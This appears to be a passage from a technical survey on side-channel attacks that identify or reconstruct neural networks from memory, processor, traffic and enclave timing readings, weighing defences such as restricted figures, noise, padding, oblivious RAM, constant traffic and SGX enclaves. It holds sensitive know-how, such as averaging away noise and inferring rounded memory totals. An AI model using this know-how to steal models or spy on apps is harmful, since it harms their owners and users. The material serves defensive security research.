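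At the strongest setting, retraining helped all five attackers, with the largest gain in accuracy from 45.5 to 56.5% and the smallest from 52.9 to 54.7%. At weaker settings, the defence had hardly reduced the attackers' accuracy, and retraining made two of them slightly worse. The defence did much more harm to the owner, whose VGG-19 fell from 72.4 to 2.4% accuracy at the strongest setting. Etim and colleagues blame the use of the same publicly known replacements for every image, and suggest making the replacements random or dependent on the image.

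However, randomizing the obfuscation on every run doesn't necessarily defeat an attacker who retrains. *Hound* (2024) trains a classifier to find where encryption starts in side-channel traces from a processor that randomly changes its clock frequency to disguise them. The attacker can't turn off the frequency changes, so they record training traces on an identical device with them on. The classifier still learned to find the start of encryption.

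Even attackers who don't retrain may keep part of their accuracy. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used network traffic to identify which of ten cloud language models was answering. Rewording the prompts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

### What carries over to RAM and CPU readings

NeuroUnlock relied on GPU counters that gave each operator's running time, memory traffic and cache use, and reading them required administrator rights. Its random networks had 4 to 12 convolutions and processed 32×32-pixel images. NeuroUnlock left transformers and larger images to future work. An attacker who sees only total RAM and CPU use has no layer sequence to translate, so the LERs in these tests don't predict how well that attacker would do.

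The idea of training on obfuscated models does carry over. It is simpler for fingerprinting, as in the earlier comparison of ten models by peak RAM, because the attacker only needs recordings of obfuscated copies and doesn't have to reverse the obfuscation. Patwari and colleagues recorded 400 runs per family for their RAM classifier. With the same number, an attacker could record 20 obfuscated copies of a model 20 times each.

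This attack requires access to the tool, or to one that makes similar changes. A developer could modify a public tool and keep the new version private, which would make an attacker's reference recordings less useful. That protection would last only until someone obtained the new version or worked out its changes from a protected app.

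## What else could hide a model's resource use?

Most trace obfuscation rewrites the model, so an owner has to apply it to each model. Other defences leave the model unchanged and alter what the system running it reveals. Many of these require changes by the maker of the operating system or chip, but one such change can protect every model on a device.

| Defence | What it hides | Main cost | What can still leak |
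|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted usage figures | Memory and processor readings | Some monitoring tools stop working | Timing, caches, processor frequency |
| Noisy usage figures | Exact values | Less accurate monitoring | Averages over many readings |
| Padded memory | The model's own peak | Unused RAM | Running time, processor load |
| Hidden memory addresses | Which data the chip uses | Much slower memory | Amount and timing of traffic |
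| Constant memory traffic | Differences between layers | New hardware, some delay | Total running time |
| Enclave | Contents of memory | Special hardware | Timing, especially to whoever controls the operating system |

### Restricting who can read the figures

The attack on Jetson boards used a monitoring tool that any user can run. Patwari and colleagues suggest three defenses, which they did not test: disabling the tool, allowing only administrators to run it, or having a security program check all running processes and stop any suspicious use of the tool.

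Restricting the tool would not be enough, because any program could still read total memory use from Linux's memory file, which gives it in kilobytes instead of whole megabytes. RAM use alone was enough to identify 98.3% of the known networks, so an attacker without the tool would probably lose little accuracy.

Suspicious access to usage figures is also hard to define, because ordinary apps read them too. In *The Danger of Minimum Exposures* (2023), Wang, Guan and colleagues examined 5,857 iPhone apps and found that 4,243 contained all three functions needed for an attack based on such figures.

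Linux administrators can hide each program's readings from other users. A documentation patch archived by Openwall (2020) describes another setting, which shows only a chosen part of the system's status files. Administrators could use it to hide the file with the memory total, but any program can also get the amount of free memory directly from the Linux kernel, so the total would remain available.

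Android has blocked apps' access to per-program memory figures but not to the total. According to Android Developers' *ActivityManager* reference page, ordinary apps on Android 10 and later get memory figures only for their own processes, and zeros for all others. If an app requests the figures too often, it gets the previous result again. Google made this change in August 2018, and security may not have been the main reason. In *Throttle requests to ActivityManager.getProcessMemoryInfo()*, Hackborn (2018) explains that requests are limited because each one takes a lot of resources to process, and doesn't mention side channels.

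The function therefore no longer provides the kind of reading that Jana and Shmatikov used to recognize web pages. Any app can still ask for the memory state of the whole system, which is the kind of reading Patwari and colleagues used. The reference page advises against asking repeatedly but doesn't give a limit. Lin, Wong and colleagues also point out in *Peep With A Mirror* that the sandbox between Android apps doesn't cover the processor's caches.

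Apple's iOS gives apps only system-wide totals, and in 2017 Apple limited how often apps could get updated totals. The limit for the main memory statistics was two updates a second. Before the change, a malicious app could learn about the presence and operation of other apps, according to the security notes for iOS 11.1, reproduced by Vulners (2017).

XiaoFeng Wang, one of the researchers Apple credited with finding the problem, later worked on the 2023 study, which showed that limiting the rate had not solved it. Wang and colleagues combined memory, network and processor figures to identify which of 100 apps was opening on an iPhone. Their program was right 91.5% of the time when it requested the figures 500 times a second and 78.0% of the time at five requests a second, compared with 1% for guessing. At 50 requests a second or fewer, processor time no longer helped, but memory and network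 figures still did. The researchers reported the attack to Apple in December 2022, and the newest version they tested was iOS 16.2.

To choose which figures to combine, they searched for the set with the highest merit score:

merit = k × a ÷ √(k + k × (k − 1) × b)

Here k is the number of signals, a is their average correlation with the app, and b is their average correlation with each other. Two signals with a = 0.6 score 0.6 if they carry the same information (b = 1), but 0.85 if they are independent (b = 0). Several weak signals that seem harmless alone can therefore reveal a lot together.

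Nobody seems to have tested how a rate limit affects the recognition of neural networks, as opposed to apps. At two readings a second, the eight-second window from the Jetson experiments would contain 16 readings instead of about 5,000. Those readings would be too far apart to separate layers that last a few milliseconds, but they might still show how memory rises while a model loads.

Restrictions can also leave other routes to the same signal open. Gao and colleagues bypassed Linux's restriction on the energy meter in Docker containers and on one type of server rented from Amazon. Every program could also still read the processor's frequency.

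### Adding noise

An operating system could give apps slightly wrong figures instead of denying their requests. Wang and colleagues tested this with a tool called Wheels. It finds the most revealing set of signals, adds a little random noise to the signal that contributes most, and repeats until no set scores above a threshold.

Wheels reduced the accuracy of app identification from 94.1% to 1.9%, and of website identification from 93.7% to 1.6%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Three quarters of the errors it introduced were smaller than 0.4% of the true figure. Such small errors can be enough because the attack relies on changes between consecutive readings. On a phone with 2,000 MB in use, a 0.4% error is 8 MB, and memory use rarely changes that much in two milliseconds.

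Noise can also disrupt legitimate apps. For example, a count of packets sent should never fall, so Wheels adjusts its noise to preserve such rules. Wang and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

Random noise did much less against DeepSniffer, Hu and colleagues' attack on a GPU's memory traffic. According to *NeuroUnlock*, noise of 5 to 30% of the signal's amplitude raised the attack's layer error rate (LER) only from 0.08 to 0.16, or from four errors to eight in a 50-layer network. One likely reason is that many layers differ by far more than 30%. The fully connected layer in the earlier example moves about 400 times as many bytes per multiply-add as the convolution, so noise of this size would not make them look alike.

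Averaging weakens noise further because random errors partly cancel out, and an attacker may need only one run. The classifier in the Jetson experiments averages the readings within stretches of a trace, so it would remove much of the noise. The Jetson attacker collected 400 readings in about 0.6 seconds. If each reading had an independent error of typically 10 MB, the average of those 400 would typically be off by only 10 ÷ √400 = 0.5 MB.

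The defender can keep the same error for a whole run, but the attacker can then average over runs. Telling two models apart with about 98% accuracy takes roughly this many:

runs = (4 × typical error ÷ difference between the models)²

In the DynaMO study, the unprotected PoseNet and MNASNet peaked at 38.8 and 37.7 MB of memory. With a typical error of 10 MB, an attacker would need about 1,300 runs to distinguish them. A camera that classifies ten images a second would complete those in just over two minutes. Distinguishing LeNet from the fruit-recognition model, whose peaks are 7.3 MB apart, would take only 30 runs. Doubling the typical error would quadruple the number of runs needed.

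This calculation assumes that the attacker can tell when the same model is running again and that the noise is new each time. An operating system could therefore slow the attacker down by changing the noise less often.

A developer who can't change the operating system could add noise by reserving and releasing memory at random, much as the encryption program did by accident in the Jetson experiments. This defense uses real memory, and averaging weakens it in the same way.

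### Giving models the same memory footprint

An owner can make two models use exactly the same amount of memory by padding, which means reserving memory that a model doesn't need. Averaging then doesn't help distinguish them by memory use.

The published peak RAM of the ten unprotected models in the DynaMO study allows a rough estimate of how much memory padding would add, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test padding. The largest model, MiDaS, peaks at 253.8 MB. Padding all ten to that size would make their peaks identical, but it would raise the average peak from 58.4 to 253.8 MB, an increase to about 4.3 times the original. LeNet, which peaks at 6.2 MB, would use 41 times as much memory as before.

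Rounding each peak up to the next power of two would use less memory, an average of 76 MB. The skin-cancer model, MNASNet, SqueezeNet, EfficientNet and PoseNet would all use 64 MB. The other five would each have a unique size, from 8 MB for LeNet to 256 MB for MiDaS.

The remaining leak can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that is equally likely to go either way. If all ten models are equally likely:

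leak = sum over all sizes of share × log₂(1 ÷ share)

"Share" is the fraction of models with that size. Without padding, each of the 10 models has a different peak, so the leak is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Padding to powers of two reduces the leak to 5 × 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.16 bits.

| Padding | Average peak | Compared with no padding | Leak | Expected correct guesses out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
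| None | 58.4 MB | 1.0 times | 3.32 bits | 10 |
| Up to 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 MB | 76.0 MB | 1.3 times | 2.16 bits | 6 |
| Up to 16, 64 or 256 MB | 92.8 MB | 1.6 times | 1.37 bits | 3 |
| Up to 43.4, 97.8 or 253.8 MB | 69.9 MB | 1.2 times | 0.92 bits | 3 |
| All to 253.8 MB | 253.8 MB | 4.3 times | 0 bits | 1 |

Padding memory use to sizes chosen for these ten models works better than padding to powers of two, because eight of the models need 43.4 MB or less. But the two largest models, SSD and MiDaS, can still be identified by their padded sizes. Padding to 16, 64 or 256 MB uses more memory but gives every model the same padded size as at least one other.

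Padding a model to a given size hides it only if other models use the same size. A developer who pads a model to 43.4 MB when nobody else does may make it easier to recognize. The makers of operating systems or frameworks would be better placed than individual developers to set standard sizes.

These figures also cover only peak memory use. To hide how its memory use changes over time, a program would have to allocate all its memory at the start and keep it until the end. On Linux it would also have to write to the padding, because reserved memory doesn't count as in use until the program writes to it.

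PoseNet and the skin-cancer model would both use 64 MB, but their running times would still differ. PoseNet took about a third longer on the workstation in the DynaMO study. The app could delay every answer until a fixed time has passed, but the processor would be idle for part of that time, and the idle period would show in its load. Filling the gap with useless calculations would hide it but use more battery power.

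An operating system could instead round the memory figures it reports, which takes no extra RAM. An attacker could get around this if memory use stays steady for long enough. Suppose the system rounds down to multiples of 64 MB and reports 1,216 MB. The attacker's program reserves and fills memory 1 MB at a time, and after 20 MB the reported figure jumps to 1,280 MB. The true total before the program began filling memory must have been about 1,260 MB.

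### Hiding memory traffic

Padding hides how much memory a model takes up, but not which addresses the chip reads and writes. Hua, Zhang and Suh worked out a network's dimensions from those addresses, even though the data was encrypted.

Oblivious RAM hides the pattern of addresses. It moves data to a new random location after each use and mixes real accesses with unnecessary ones, so an observer can't tell whether the chip is using the same data again. *NeuroUnlock* cites an older estimate that this makes a network take about ten times as long to run. At that rate, the 23-millisecond convolution in the earlier example would take 230 milliseconds. Newer designs may be faster.

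Hiding the addresses doesn't necessarily hide how much data the chip moves at each moment. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, showed that the amount of data moved over time can be enough to identify layers. Accelerators usually can't hold all of a layer's weights at once, so the compiler cuts them into blocks, which the chip loads as needed. The size and number of blocks depend on the layer's dimensions, so different layers produce different traffic patterns.

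Banerjee and colleagues ran six image classifiers on an experimental accelerator and recorded, 250,000 times a second, how many bytes it read. Their attacker saw neither the data nor the addresses. When the researchers supplied the true boundaries between layers, the attacker classified 82.6% of the layers correctly from running time alone, and 95.3% after adding traffic patterns.

Finding the boundaries was harder. The attack detected 73.9% of them overall, and for ResNet-50 only about a third of the boundaries it reported were real. The 95.3% figure therefore applies only to the second half of the attack under ideal conditions. The attack also relied on a counter built into the accelerator to measure memory traffic. Banerjee and colleagues argue that an ordinary program sharing the memory could measure the same traffic through delays, but they didn't demonstrate this.

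They also tested a defence that keeps the traffic constant. The accelerator splits its requests into equal pieces and sends them at regular intervals. It sends fake requests when the model needs less data, and the model has to wait when it needs more.

With this defence, the attack on VGG-16 reported roughly 100,000 boundaries to find the 11 real ones. On the three ResNets, it couldn't find the real boundaries even with 10,000 false ones for each real one. At a constant 200 MB a second, the models took 14.6% longer on average and 19.3% longer in the worst case. A higher rate would shorten the delays but waste more bandwidth.

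The total running time can still leak. At 200 MB a second, a model whose traffic lasts 0.3 seconds can't have read more than 60 MB. To hide this, the accelerator would have to keep sending fake requests after the model has finished.

Using the same block size for every layer would need no new hardware. But the best size varies between layers, and when Banerjee and colleagues tried 800 combinations of settings for each model, some took 1.6 to 2 times as long as the fastest.

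Constant traffic adds much less overhead than oblivious RAM is estimated to, but it solves a different problem, since Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the addresses were already encrypted. Neither defence hides a model's effect on total RAM use, and an app developer can't add either one to a customer's phone.

### Running the model inside an enclave

An enclave keeps a model's weights secret from other software and also blocks some side channels. Flush+Reload attacks fail against SGX, Intel's enclave technology, because SGX enclaves don't share memory with other programs. Updates to Intel's processors also obscure the energy readings while SGX is on.

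Timing can still leak information from an enclave. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents DLS, an attack that reconstructs image networks running in SGX enclaves. The attacker controls the operating system, either as the operator of a cloud server or after taking over a device. They can't read the enclave's memory, but they can interrupt the program inside it. DLS sets a timer that stops the program after nearly every instruction and records how long each one took.

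Most instructions take about equally long, so a single time reveals little, but a series of times can identify the function that was running, such as convolution or pooling. DLS first divides the trace into functions, which gives the sequence of layers. It then looks for shorter pieces of code within each function to find further dimensions.

Many dimensions show up as repetitions. In TFLite, a convolution uses three nested loops, over the kernel's height, its width and the input channels. Each time a loop ends, the program executes a few extra instructions before the next multiplication. A 3×3 kernel with 64 input channels would therefore produce a longer gap after every 64 multiplications and an even longer one after every 192. Counting the multiplications between gaps gives the number of channels and the kernel size.

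The timer sometimes catches two instructions at once, or none, and other conditions in the processor also affect the measurements. DLS reduces this noise by averaging several traces, since the attacker can run the model repeatedly.

Park and colleagues tested DLS on 100 random networks for each of three software libraries. The table gives the share of layers and dimensions that the attack recovered correctly.

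| Library | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0–100% |
| TFLite | 96.4% | 68.2–100% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5–100% |

For TFLite and ONNX Runtime, DLS found the exact number and types of layers in every network, so its only errors were in the dimensions. With TFLite, it recovered every kernel size but only 58% of the block sizes in max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block.

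The recovered architectures made it easier to fool the original models. Images altered using them misled a small VGG network 83.4% of the time, compared with at most 46.3% for images altered using standard or random networks. For LeNet, the figures were 57.8% and 34.0%.

The attacker needs to know which version of the library the model uses and have a copy of the program that runs in the enclave, but doesn't need a copy of the model itself. All the test networks were convolutional image classifiers. Park and colleagues expect DLS to work on other types of network, but they didn't test any transformers.

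An ordinary app that reads RAM and CPU totals can't interrupt an enclave in this way. The app could still see how busy the processor is, but it might learn less from memory. Early versions of SGX required an enclave to take all its memory at startup, which would work much like padding. Park and colleagues didn't test attacks on RAM or CPU totals.

They expect combining enclaves with obfuscation to help little, because existing tools were not designed for this kind of attack and an obfuscated network can itself be worth stealing.

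A more direct defence, called AEX-Notify, notifies the enclave when an interruption has occurred. The enclave then loads the memory it is about to use before the program continues, which makes it hard for the attacker to interrupt the program after exactly one instruction. This requires a recent processor and suitable software. Intel's own development kit supports it, but according to Park and colleagues, most of the other popular toolkits for building enclave programs did not yet support it. Park and colleagues tested DLS only on SGX, so their attack still needs tests on other hardware. Researchers have interrupted programs in similar ways on Arm's TrustZone, which many phones use for protected code.
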